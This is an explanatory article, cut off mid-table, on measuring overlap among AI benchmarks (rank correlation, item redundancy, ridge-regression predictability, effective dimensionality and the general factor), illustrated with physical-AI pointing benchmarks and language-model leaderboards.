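# Redundancy in pooled AI benchmarks and how to merge them by capability

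## What does it mean for AI benchmarks to overlap?

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models, made up of a published set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of scoring the answers. Anyone can run a model on it and compare the score with those of other models. One question or task, together with its scoring rule, is an *item*. An item may be a multiple-choice question about chemistry, a bug to fix in a real software project, or a photograph with a request to point at the free space between two cups. The model answers the photograph item with image coordinates, and the answer is right if the point lands inside a target area that comes with the item.

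Developers usually test a model on several benchmarks, called a *suite*, and report the scores side by side. The scores of several models on a suite make up a *score matrix*, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A finer version has one column per item. The matrix below comes from *RoboPIN* (2026), a report on a model that reasons about what a robot sees. Its five benchmarks all test pointing at things or places in images, and its four models date from 2025.

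| Model | VABench-P | RoboRefit | Where2Place | RefSpatial | RoboAfford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.1 | 44.7 | 39.7 | 21.6 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7 | 38.4 | 49.6 | 36.5 | 23.4 |
| MiMo-Embodied | 46.9 | 82.3 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 69.8 |
| Embodied-R1 | 66.0 | 85.6 | 69.5 | 39.7 | 67.2 |

The easy way to combine these five benchmarks into a single test is a *simple union*, which keeps every item without checking for repeats. *Consolidation* instead merges them into a smaller set that keeps *coverage* and drops *redundancy*. Coverage is the range of abilities that the items test, with enough items for each. Redundancy is the part of a benchmark's information that the rest of the suite already supplies. *A2Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues for "capability-aware consolidation rather than simple union". "Capability-aware" means that someone, or in this case a team of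 AI agents, sorts the items by ability before choosing among them.

Many reports average the benchmark scores instead of merging the benchmarks. Like a simple union, an average doesn't account for overlap. A union gives a benchmark with 2,000 items ten times the weight of one with 200, whereas a plain average weights them equally.

### Why suites keep growing

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks for language models appearing, and models beating them, "with clockwork regularity". One reason is *saturation*, which means the best models score so close together, near the highest level any model has reached, that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the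 uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of items. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

If a benchmark's items and answers also leak into a model's training data, the model can score well without having the ability being tested. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 and that became a standard entry in model announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so it may need replacing too. Keeping the items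 secret may not solve the problem. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

So people write a lot of new tests. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. Submissions to it rose from 252 in 2021 to 1,820 in 2024, according to *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025). The premise of each new benchmark is that it measures something the existing ones don't. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that nobody had been checking that premise for "physical AI", meaning models that have to understand and act in physical space.

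Meanwhile, the old tests often stay on the list. For example, *ACE-Brain-0.6* (2026), an October report on a small open model for robot vision, is about one broad skill, *grounding*, or connecting a description in words to the right place in an image. It tests this skill on seven public benchmarks: RefSpatial, PointArena, PixMo-Count, RoboSpatial, Where2Place, RoboAfford and part of ShareRobot. Where2Place and RoboSpatial date from 2024. The answers in all seven are points, counts, or yes or no.

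ACE-Brain-0.6 averages 75.41 over the seven grounding tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averages 73.68. But Astra scores higher on PixMo-Count, RefSpatial and PointArena, and lower on the other four. The gap between the averages is so small that a different choice of seven grounding tests might well have put Astra ahead.

The practice is common. Navasardyan and Davtyan list several other model reports that test pointing three or four times, including those for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and the Chinese model RoboBrain 2.0. *LightNav-0* (2026), a report on a navigation model, averages eight benchmark columns with equal weight, and at least three of them are pointing tests.

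### Three kinds of overlap

When people say that two benchmarks overlap, they may mean that their items look alike, that both carry the same label, or that both rank models in the same order.

The most literal kind of overlap is in content. Zhang and colleagues show pairs of nearly identical questions from different benchmarks. One in RefSpatial-Bench asks for a free spot behind a pink cup, equally far from a red bowl, and one in Where2Place asks for spots between a blue mug and an orange bowl. Two other benchmarks both ask which movement a robot should make to close a drawer. Software can look for this repetition without testing any models. It converts each text or picture into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar items get similar lists, and then compares the lists.

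Two benchmarks overlap in label when both are described as testing the same ability, such as "pointing" or "spatial reasoning". A named ability that can cover items from different benchmarks is called a *capability dimension*. Labels are a matter of judgement, and experts sometimes group the same benchmarks differently. Navasardyan and Davtyan put RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place in one group because both ask for a location. *ACE-Brain-0.6* puts RefSpatial under referring to things by their position, and Where2Place under spatial relations and free space. Neither grouping is wrong, because the first is based on the form of the answer and the second on what the question requires.

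Overlap of ordering is visible only in a score matrix. In the table above, VABench-P and RoboRefit both rank Embodied-R1 first, followed by MiMo-Embodied, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores are far apart because RoboRefit is easier for these models (MiMo-Embodied gets 46.9 on VABench-P and 82.3 on RoboRefit). Running either benchmark alone would have been enough to find the order of the four models.

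### Rank correlation

Two orderings rarely match exactly, so researchers use *rank correlation* to measure how closely they match. It runs from 1, when the orders are identical, to −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other. The two common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau.

Take five models. One benchmark orders them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another orders them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, so that the last two change places. Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves. The first three models don't move, and the last two move by one place each. Squaring these differences $d$ and adding them up gives 2, and with $n = 5$ models and no ties

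$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs come in the same order on both benchmarks and one pair comes in the opposite order, so

$$\tau = \frac{9 - 1}{10} = 0.8.$$

Rho and tau can differ on the same evidence, which matters when one paper reports rho and another reports tau. Tau can also be higher than rho. If the top of five models on the first benchmark drops to last on the second and the other four each move up one place, rho is 0 and tau is 0.2. Rho squares each model's change in rank, so a single large drop lowers it a lot.

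Both measures depend only on the order of the models, not on how many points separate them, which is mostly an advantage for comparing benchmarks. Average scores on the twelve benchmarks that Navasardyan and Davtyan studied range from about 30 to 82. Two tests of one skill can differ that much in difficulty and still rank the models identically, in which case both measures would show perfect agreement. A swap between adjacent models also has the same effect anywhere in the list. If the top two models had changed places instead of the bottom two, rho would still be 0.9 and tau 0.8, although people who use leaderboards to find the best model would care much more about that swap.

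A rank correlation also measures only how similarly two benchmarks order a particular set of models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compares MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. Across 4,576 models, the rho between the two was about 0.5, but within a selected group of 188 of those models it was −0.64.

### How the three kinds come apart

Benchmarks with similar items often have the same label and the same ordering too, but each of these three similarities can occur without the others.

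The five benchmarks in *RoboPIN* all test pointing, but they rank models differently. GPT-5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.4 points on VABench-P and loses to it by 9.9 on Where2Place. MiMo-Embodied and Embodied-R1 also swap places between VABench-P and RefSpatial, which lowers the rho for that pair of benchmarks to 0.6. Four models are far too few to settle anything, but *Embodied Arena* (2025), a platform that compares many models for robots, found a similar split. The top three models on Where2Place had all had extra training on pointing data, yet such models did not reliably do well on VABench-P. *Embodied Arena* attributes this to VABench-P's more intricate instructions and more varied scenes, and to overfitting in some of the specialised models, which got better at a narrow form of pointing but lost some broader understanding. If so, "pointing" includes at least two abilities, and a model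 can be good at one and bad at the other.

Benchmarks with different labels can also order models almost identically. BBH is a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, while MMLU-Pro has exam-style questions in 14 subjects, from biology to economics, yet Sha and Zhao found a rho of 0.96 between their model rankings. Within MMLU-Pro, the 14 subject scores behave almost like a single score. Wu and colleagues report that the history questions in MMLU, the older test on which MMLU-Pro builds, order models more like MMLU's chemistry questions than like a different history benchmark. They suspect that shared question formats or leaked training data contribute to this.

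Benchmarks can also put models in much the same order when their questions have little in common. Wu and colleagues compared 89 benchmarks by the meaning of their questions and, separately, by how they ordered 32 models. The similarity between questions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same text, whether or not the benchmarks belonged to the same category. Yet almost all the correlations between orderings were high.

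Questions that look alike can test different abilities. For example, two questions that Zhang and colleagues count as redundant both ask which object is closest and include a chair among the possible answers. One, from VSI-Bench, uses a video walkthrough of a room, while the other, from EmbSpatial-Bench, uses a single picture. A model that is good with still images but bad at keeping track of a room over time could answer only the second correctly. Near-identical wording is a reason to suspect redundancy, but confirming it requires comparing models' answers.

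### Ranking models and profiling them

How much overlap matters depends on the suite's purpose. Some suites are meant to *rank* models from best to worst overall, and others to *profile* them by showing what each model is good and bad at. Many reports try to do both with the same data. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for instance, combines 15 benchmarks into one score for "embodied reasoning", half of it from spatial tests and half from question answering. It also regroups the items of five pointing benchmarks by type, with separate results for pointing that needs spatial reasoning and for counting by pointing.

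In the *RoboPIN* matrix, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same average over the five benchmarks (33.9 and 33.4) but very different profiles. Their scores differ by at least six points on every benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead on some and GPT-5 ahead on others.

Testing the same ability repeatedly makes an overall ranking more precise, but it also gives that ability more weight. Where2Place has only 100 items, so a model that gets 70% of them right has a standard error of about 4.6 points from the small number of items alone. Adding the 200 items of RefSpatial-Bench would reduce this to about 2.6 points if the two benchmarks really test the same thing. But an ability that three benchmarks test counts three times in the average, though nobody decided that it was three times as important. If all the benchmarks in a suite order the models alike, the extra weight doesn't harm the ranking,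 and the only loss is the cost of running them. If they don't, models that are strong in the most-tested ability move up.

A profile mostly avoids the weight problem because each ability gets its own score, so a thousand pointing items cannot outweigh the result for planning. But a profile can look more detailed than it is. Fourteen subject scores that rise and fall together hold little more information than one. Sha and Zhao point out that this kind of narrowness is a virtue in a focused test. The parts of MATH all measure nearly the same thing, which is fine because MATH is supposed to measure mathematics. Narrowness becomes a defect when people use one narrow test, or several that measure the same thing, as if they covered a wide field.

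The two purposes can lead to opposite decisions about the same pair of benchmarks. Suppose a planning test and a counting test happen to order all of today's models alike. Either test alone is enough to rank those models overall, but a profile still needs both. The next model might plan well and count badly, and a suite without the counting test wouldn't show that weakness.

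## How is overlap measured, and how much is there?

Researchers measure overlap mainly from score matrices, commonly in four ways. They average a benchmark's correlations with others in its field, look for pairs of benchmarks that rank models alike, predict one benchmark's scores from the rest, or estimate how many independent directions the whole matrix contains.

### Average correlation within a field

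Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, studied tests for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They assume that tests of similar abilities should rank models similarly. To score one benchmark, they correlate its ranking of the models with the ranking on every other benchmark in the same field and take the average. If there are $l$ benchmarks and $K_i$ is the ranking on benchmark $i$, its redundancy is

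$$\rho(Y_i) = \frac{1}{l-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{corr}(K_i, K_j).$$

For example, among the five pointing benchmarks in the RoboPIN matrix, VABench-P has a Spearman's rho of 1 with RoboRefit, 0.8 with Where2Place, 0.8 with RoboAfford and 0.6 with RefSpatial, so its redundancy is the average, 0.8. RefSpatial has the lowest redundancy of the five, 0.7. The average does not show that VABench-P and RoboRefit rank the four models identically.

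Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied the measure to four benchmarks of visual mathematics (MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath), using the scores of 37 models. The correlations were not particularly strong, and MathVista's were the lowest. About 30–40% of MathVista's questions were not standard mathematics. Some asked about charts or scientific figures, and others were general questions about a picture. Removing the general questions raised MathVista's correlations with the other three benchmarks, and also removing some questions that were labelled "maths" but had little mathematical content raised them again. A low correlation can therefore come from a distinct ability or from questions that don't belong in the benchmark.

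A high redundancy value is ambiguous too. It could be a reason to drop a benchmark, since others rank the models in much the same order. But for anyone who can run only one benchmark in a field, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend the one with the highest value, because it best represents the rest.

The same formula can measure overlap within a single benchmark by comparing its named abilities instead of whole benchmarks. MMBench, for example, has separate scores for abilities such as recognising celebrities, judging spatial relationships and reading text in images. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlations between these scores separately for the 50 best and 50 worst models on MMBench. Most pairs of abilities correlated above 0.6 among the worst models. The correlations were much lower among the best, especially for celebrity recognition, which depends more on knowledge than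 on perception.

Their explanation is that weak models tend to improve at everything together, whereas strong models have the basics and differ in harder skills. They advise excluding models that do badly on everything from such an analysis. Another possible explanation is that strong models' scores are closer together. Chance would then determine more of their ranking, which would lower correlations even if the abilities were no more distinct. Comparing the two groups doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

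### Redundancy among items

A benchmark can also have more items than it needs. To test for this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues draw a random share $A\%$ of the items, rank the models on that share alone, and correlate the result with the ranking on the full benchmark, $R_{\text{GT}}$. They repeat the draw $T = 100$ times and average:

$$\rho(A\%) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{corr}(R_{A\%_t}, R_{\text{GT}}).$$

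Across 18 benchmarks, half of the items or fewer were typically enough for a correlation of 0.95, so the researchers call at least 50% of the items redundant. Ranking the strongest models took more items than ranking the weakest, and the number varied a lot between benchmarks. Ranking the top 50 models on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, took nearly 80% of its items. Predicting the models' actual scores, rather than just their ranking, took over 90% of the items.

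This result doesn't mean that half of the questions repeat the other half. A random half of a long exam can rank students well even if every question is different, because luck averages out over many questions.

The threshold of 0.95 is also easier to reach than it looks, since the sampled half is part of the full set with which it is compared. Suppose two halves of a benchmark have equally spread scores and correlate with each other at $r$. Each half then correlates with the full benchmark at

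$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}},$$

which reaches 0.95 when $r$ is only about 0.81. (This holds exactly for Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, and roughly for rank correlation.) A benchmark can therefore pass the test even though its two halves order the models somewhat differently.

Researchers may be able to estimate item redundancy without testing many models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) estimates it from features inside a language model, which are patterns of internal activity triggered by the benchmark's questions. Across 17 benchmarks, these estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy calculated from the scores of 26 model checkpoints. That is good enough for a first look at a new benchmark, but not for deciding which questions to delete.

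### Correlation between pairs

Averages can hide near-duplicates, so the obvious next step is to look at every pair. A suite of $m$ benchmarks has $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and its mean correlation is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}.$$

Navasardyan and Davtyan did this for their physical-AI suite of 12 benchmarks, which form 66 pairs. They started with 152 models and kept the 51 that had scores on at least eight of the benchmarks. Published reports still left many gaps, so Navasardyan and Davtyan ran 159 of the 564 evaluations themselves.

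The mean Spearman's rho was 0.487. No pair had a negative correlation, and 34 of the 66 were above 0.5. Two pairs stood out:

- EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench, at 0.876. Both ask multiple-choice questions about a single image.
- Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, the suite's two pointing benchmarks, at 0.860.

The next-highest pair, ERQA and RealWorldQA, had a correlation of 0.758. At the other extreme, the correlation was 0.002 between VSI-Bench, which uses videos, and BLINK, whose questions mostly involve comparing several images. A model's rank on one gives essentially no information about its rank on the other.

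Navasardyan and Davtyan call the top two pairs "substitutes" because they exceed 0.8. Sha and Zhao suggest a threshold of 0.9 for suspecting redundancy, which neither pair meets. With about 50 models, the 95% confidence intervals are too wide to choose between the two rules (0.78 to 0.93 for the first pair and 0.73 to 0.93 for the second). Any cut-off is a convention, and it should depend on what someone plans to do with the pair, since dropping a benchmark permanently requires stronger evidence than skipping it in a quick test.

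### Predicting one benchmark from the rest

A benchmark with no near-duplicate can still add little if several others each cover part of it. To detect this, Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each benchmark's scores from scores on the other eleven. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and so works better when predictors overlap.

For each benchmark, they set one model aside, fitted the regression on the remaining models and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model. If $y_m$ is the true score of model $m$, $\hat y_{-m}$ the prediction made without it and $\bar y$ the average score, then

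$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (y_m - \hat y_{-m})^2}{\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the prediction is no better than guessing the average every time.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | Pointing at free space | 0.727 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing from a description | 0.721 |
| ERQA | Reasoning and planning for robots | 0.706 |
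| CV-Bench | Depth and counting | 0.614 |
| MindCube | Building a mental model from several views | 0.599 |
| SAT | Scenes with movement | 0.468 |
| EmbSpatial-Bench | Spatial relations from the viewer's position | 0.463 |
| OmniSpatial | Broad spatial understanding | 0.453 |
| VSI-Bench | Spatial reasoning from video | 0.421 |
| BLINK | Perception across several images | 0.378 |
| RoboSpatial | Spatial reasoning for robots | 0.351 |
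| RealWorldQA | Questions about everyday photographs | 0.319 |

The pairwise correlations missed ERQA's overlap with the rest of the suite. No single benchmark correlates closely with ERQA, but its scores can be predicted from the others almost as well as those of the two pointing benchmarks can.

EmbSpatial-Bench has a rank correlation of 0.876 with CV-Bench, but its $R^2$ is only 0.463, even though CV-Bench is among the predictors. This is probably because $R^2$ depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while rank correlation depends only on their order. The lowest-scoring model on EmbSpatial-Bench gets 43.2, while the average is 73.2 and the standard deviation is 8.0. That model accounts for more than a quarter of the total squared variation, so a poor prediction for it would lower $R^2$ sharply.

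Holding out a model when fitting makes a large difference with so little data. In a separate analysis, Navasardyan and Davtyan used ordinary regression to fit CV-Bench to all eleven other benchmarks, with 27 models and none held out. The $R^2$ was 0.895, compared with 0.614 in the table. But with 27 models, eleven columns of random numbers would give an $R^2$ of about 0.42 on average.

A low $R^2$ may indicate a distinct ability, but Navasardyan and Davtyan caution that it may also come from noise. The number of questions in each benchmark allows a partial check. RealWorldQA has 765 questions, and its scores have a standard deviation of 9 points across models. Chance in the selection of questions can explain at most about 4% of that variance. The same calculation gives 8% for RoboSpatial and under 1% for BLINK, so a shortage of questions can't explain why these three benchmarks are hard to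 predict. Inconsistent testing could still contribute, since the scores come from many sources with different prompts and settings, and the researchers did not systematically reproduce the published ones.

### Effective dimensionality

None of these measures summarizes a whole suite in a single, easily interpreted figure. With a mean correlation of 0.487, for example, the benchmarks partly overlap, but it is hard to tell how many separate things the suite measures. Sha and Zhao propose *effective dimensionality* for this purpose.

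The calculation starts from *principal component analysis*. This finds the direction along which the models' scores vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, or component, has an *eigenvalue* $\lambda$, which is the amount of variation along it. Effective dimensionality is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

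$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the variation lies along one direction, ED is 1. If it is spread equally over $k$ directions, ED is $k$.

Take three benchmarks whose scores have been *standardized*, or rescaled to have the same average and spread. The first two give every model identical scores, and the third is unrelated to them. Their correlation matrix is

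$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. So

$$\text{ED} = \frac{(2+1+0)^2}{2^2+1^2+0^2} = \frac{9}{5} = 1.8.$$

These benchmarks plainly measure two things, but ED is slightly below 2 because the repeated one has twice the weight of the other.

For standardized scores, there is a shortcut that needs no eigenvalues. They add up to $m$, the number of benchmarks, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared correlations in the matrix. If $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between different benchmarks, then

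$$\text{ED} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,\overline{r^2}}.$$

In the example, one pair has a correlation of 1 and the other two have 0, so $\overline{r^2}$ is 1/3 and ED is again 1.8. Effective dimensionality thus summarizes the pairwise correlations and contains no information beyond them.

The shortcut also shows that adding benchmarks may barely raise a suite's effective dimensionality. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7, a suite of 12 has an effective dimensionality of 1.9 and a suite of 100 has 2.0. A suite of any size would stay below 2.04.

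### How much overlap there is

Sha and Zhao applied the measure to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models run by the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard had six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, MATH, MuSR, GPQA (difficult science questions) and IFEval (following explicit instructions). The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7 across 4,576 models.

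Much of the overlap came from BBH and MMLU-Pro, whose rank correlation was 0.96. That correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups of the models, such as a single model family or only large models. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark, because IFEval had the weakest correlations with the rest.

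Sha and Zhao divide 1.7 by 6 and conclude that only 28% of the scores carry independent information, which takes the number too literally. In the example with three benchmarks, the same division gives 60%, although two of the three (67%) are clearly distinct. They also did not standardize the six scores for the main result, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores count for more. The finding of heavy overlap is solid, but the 1.7 estimate is not reliable to its second digit.

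This leaderboard covered only open models, whose weights anyone can download. Its second version started in June 2024, and burtenshaw announced its retirement on the Hugging Face site in March 2025. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among the evaluation team's archived projects.

Overlap is about as heavy among recent benchmarks and leading models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The analysis covered 96 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were meant to represent paid work or the use of software tools, and the others covered areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and long documents. The mean rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. The first eigenvalue was 9.53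 out of a total of 12 and the second was 0.91, which gives an effective dimensionality of about 1.6.

For the physical-AI suite, Navasardyan and Davtyan report that the first component accounts for 55.2% of the variation. Effective dimensionality is therefore at most 3.1, the value it would have if the other eleven components shared the rest equally.

| Suite | Models | Benchmarks | Share of first component | Effective dimensionality |
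|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 4,576 | 6 | 75.6% | 1.7 |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% | about 1.6 |
| Physical AI | 51 | 12 | 55.2% | at most 3.1 |

The physical-AI suite looks more varied, and it may be, since Navasardyan and Davtyan chose its benchmarks partly for diversity. But its scores come from a mix of company reports, papers and new runs, whereas Artificial Analysis tests every model the same way. Differences in testing add noise, which lowers correlations and makes a suite look more varied than it is.

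In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) reached a similar result from a much larger matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of its cells had scores. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them from the others, and varied the number of underlying factors the prediction could use. Two factors gave the smallest error. The first broadly tracks a model's overall capability, and the second separates types of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other.

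They also found that in small blocks of the matrix with no gaps, the first two components always accounted for more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the blocks were so small. One had 13 benchmarks but only six models, which can differ from their average in at most five independent directions. Another had 42 models but only four benchmarks. The prediction test is more convincing because it used the whole matrix.

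Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a benchmark can still be useful even if its score can be inferred. Running it can show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the answers before.

### Biases in effective dimensionality

The effective dimensionality of a score matrix can't exceed the number of models or the number of tests, whichever is smaller. For GAIA, a test for AI assistants, Sha and Zhao had scores for 3,098 entries, but only three scores for each, one per difficulty level. They found an effective dimensionality of 1.2, but the value could not have been above 3 however varied GAIA's questions are.

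Below this ceiling, a small matrix still gives values that are too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied the same statistic for recordings of brain cells. For a matrix with $P$ rows and $Q$ columns, they found that

$$\frac{1}{\text{ED}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{ED}_{\text{true}}}.$$

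The approximation assumes that all three quantities on the right are large, so it works better for matrices of single items than for tables of six or twelve benchmark scores.

If the data are pure noise, the true dimensionality is unlimited and the last term disappears, leaving $PQ/(P+Q)$, the same baseline that Sha and Zhao derive from random matrix theory. For SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 134 AI agents, random results would give an effective dimensionality of about 106. The measured value was 7.9, so the agents' successes and failures share a lot of structure. For the six-score leaderboard, the baseline is almost exactly 6.

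BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had the highest effective dimensionalities in Sha and Zhao's collection. One version's value was 29 when measured with 153 models and 7 with ten. The formula from Chun and colleagues predicts about 8 with ten models, so the smaller number of models is enough to explain the drop.

Pass/fail results cause an error in the opposite direction. If 90% of models pass an easy task, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one, both tasks could be testing the same ability at different levels. Yet the correlation between their results is only 0.11, so they look almost independent. Luck on single tasks lowers correlations further. In simulations where Sha and Zhao knew the true number of abilities, effective dimensionality was 1.5 to 8 times too high.

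They therefore checked how many of BigCodeBench's 29 dimensions were real. First, they shuffled the results 100 times to break the connections between tasks, and counted the components in the real data that were larger than 95% of those in the shuffled data. Eight passed, the eighth only just. Then they split the models randomly into halves and looked for the same components in each. Only the first was clearly reproducible, and the second was borderline. So BigCodeBench has about eight statistically significant components, but only one or two can be described with confidence.

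Effective dimensionality can be lower than the number of significant factors, although Sha and Zhao call it an upper bound. BFCL, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, had an effective dimensionality of 1.5, but a comparison with random data found three significant factors. The two differ because effective dimensionality gives very little weight to a factor much smaller than the first.

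Small components can still improve predictions. The same kind of comparison showed only one significant factor in Zhu's data, but when Zhu predicted the four work-related benchmarks from the others, a three-factor summary did slightly better than a plain average, with an $R^2$ of 0.81 instead of 0.77. The three-factor summary did better with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

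All of these measures depend on which models are in the matrix. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by average score and calculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. On MMBench, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found the most overlap among the weakest models. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tests, so both findings may be right, but overlap does not always shrink as models improve. Anyone who wants to drop a benchmark from tests of leading models needs to measure its overlap on those models.

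## Does a high correlation mean that two benchmarks test the same ability?

Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Benchmark scores may correlate for a similar reason. Large new models tend to beat small old ones at almost everything, so a coding test and a chart-reading test could rank models alike even if the two abilities have nothing else in common. Dropping the chart-reading test because of that correlation would leave chart reading unmeasured.

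A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose a standardized benchmark score $x$ combines a model's general strength $g$ with an ability $s$ that only this benchmark tests:

$$x = \lambda g + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\, s.$$

If two benchmarks have the same $\lambda$ and unrelated specific abilities, their correlation is $\lambda^2$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the correlation is 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold above which Navasardyan and Davtyan call two benchmarks substitutes. Yet 19% of the variance in each comes from an ability that the other doesn't test.

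*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a fuller version, called a bifactor model, that applies to individual items. Each item's result depends on one factor shared by all items and another shared only by items in the same benchmark. The model assumes that these factors are uncorrelated, which *AI Cartography* acknowledges is probably unrealistic for actual capabilities.

### The general factor

The common part is called the *general factor*. It is the single dimension that captures how models that do well on one test tend to do well on most. The idea comes from research on human intelligence. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large benchmark suite. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variance.

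The three factors were correlated. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning, 0.43 with language modelling and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. There were about as many tasks as models, so the exact number of factors was not very certain. A 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used far more models, 591 on twelve tests, and found that one general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

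*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and concluded that many benchmarks "measure the same underlying construct". The single factor alone doesn't show this because, as Zhu points out, uniformly positive correlations are equally consistent with one underlying capability and with several that improve together over time.

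Still, a single number predicts a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models one capability value $C_m$ and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average $R^2$ was 0.81.

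Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. If they do, a suite that kept only benchmarks that track the general factor would not show those differences.

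### Removing general ability from the physical-AI scores

One way to test the objection is to subtract general ability from the scores and check whether the benchmarks still agree. Navasardyan and Davtyan did this for their twelve physical-AI benchmarks. They couldn't estimate general ability from those twelve, because the estimate would then include any physical skill that the benchmarks share. They used nine other measures instead:

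- MMMU and MMStar, which ask questions about images in many subjects
- MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which test knowledge and science in text
- DocVQA and OCRBench, which test reading documents and text in images
- Video-MME, which tests general understanding of video
- two LMArena ratings, one for text and one for images, based on people's votes between models' answers

Navasardyan and Davtyan used the first principal component of these nine measures as each model's general ability. For each physical benchmark, they used regression to predict the scores from general ability and subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. The *residual* is the difference, which shows how much better or worse a model does than expected from its general ability. They then correlated the residuals for every pair of benchmarks.

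The mean correlation fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 of 66 to 6. The second mean uses absolute values, so with 51 models, even unrelated benchmarks would average about 0.11 by chance.

The correlation fell more for some pairs than for others. The last column shows the same calculation for the 32 models with scores on at least four of the nine general measures.

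| Pair | Original correlation | General ability removed | Same, 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.784 | 0.836 |
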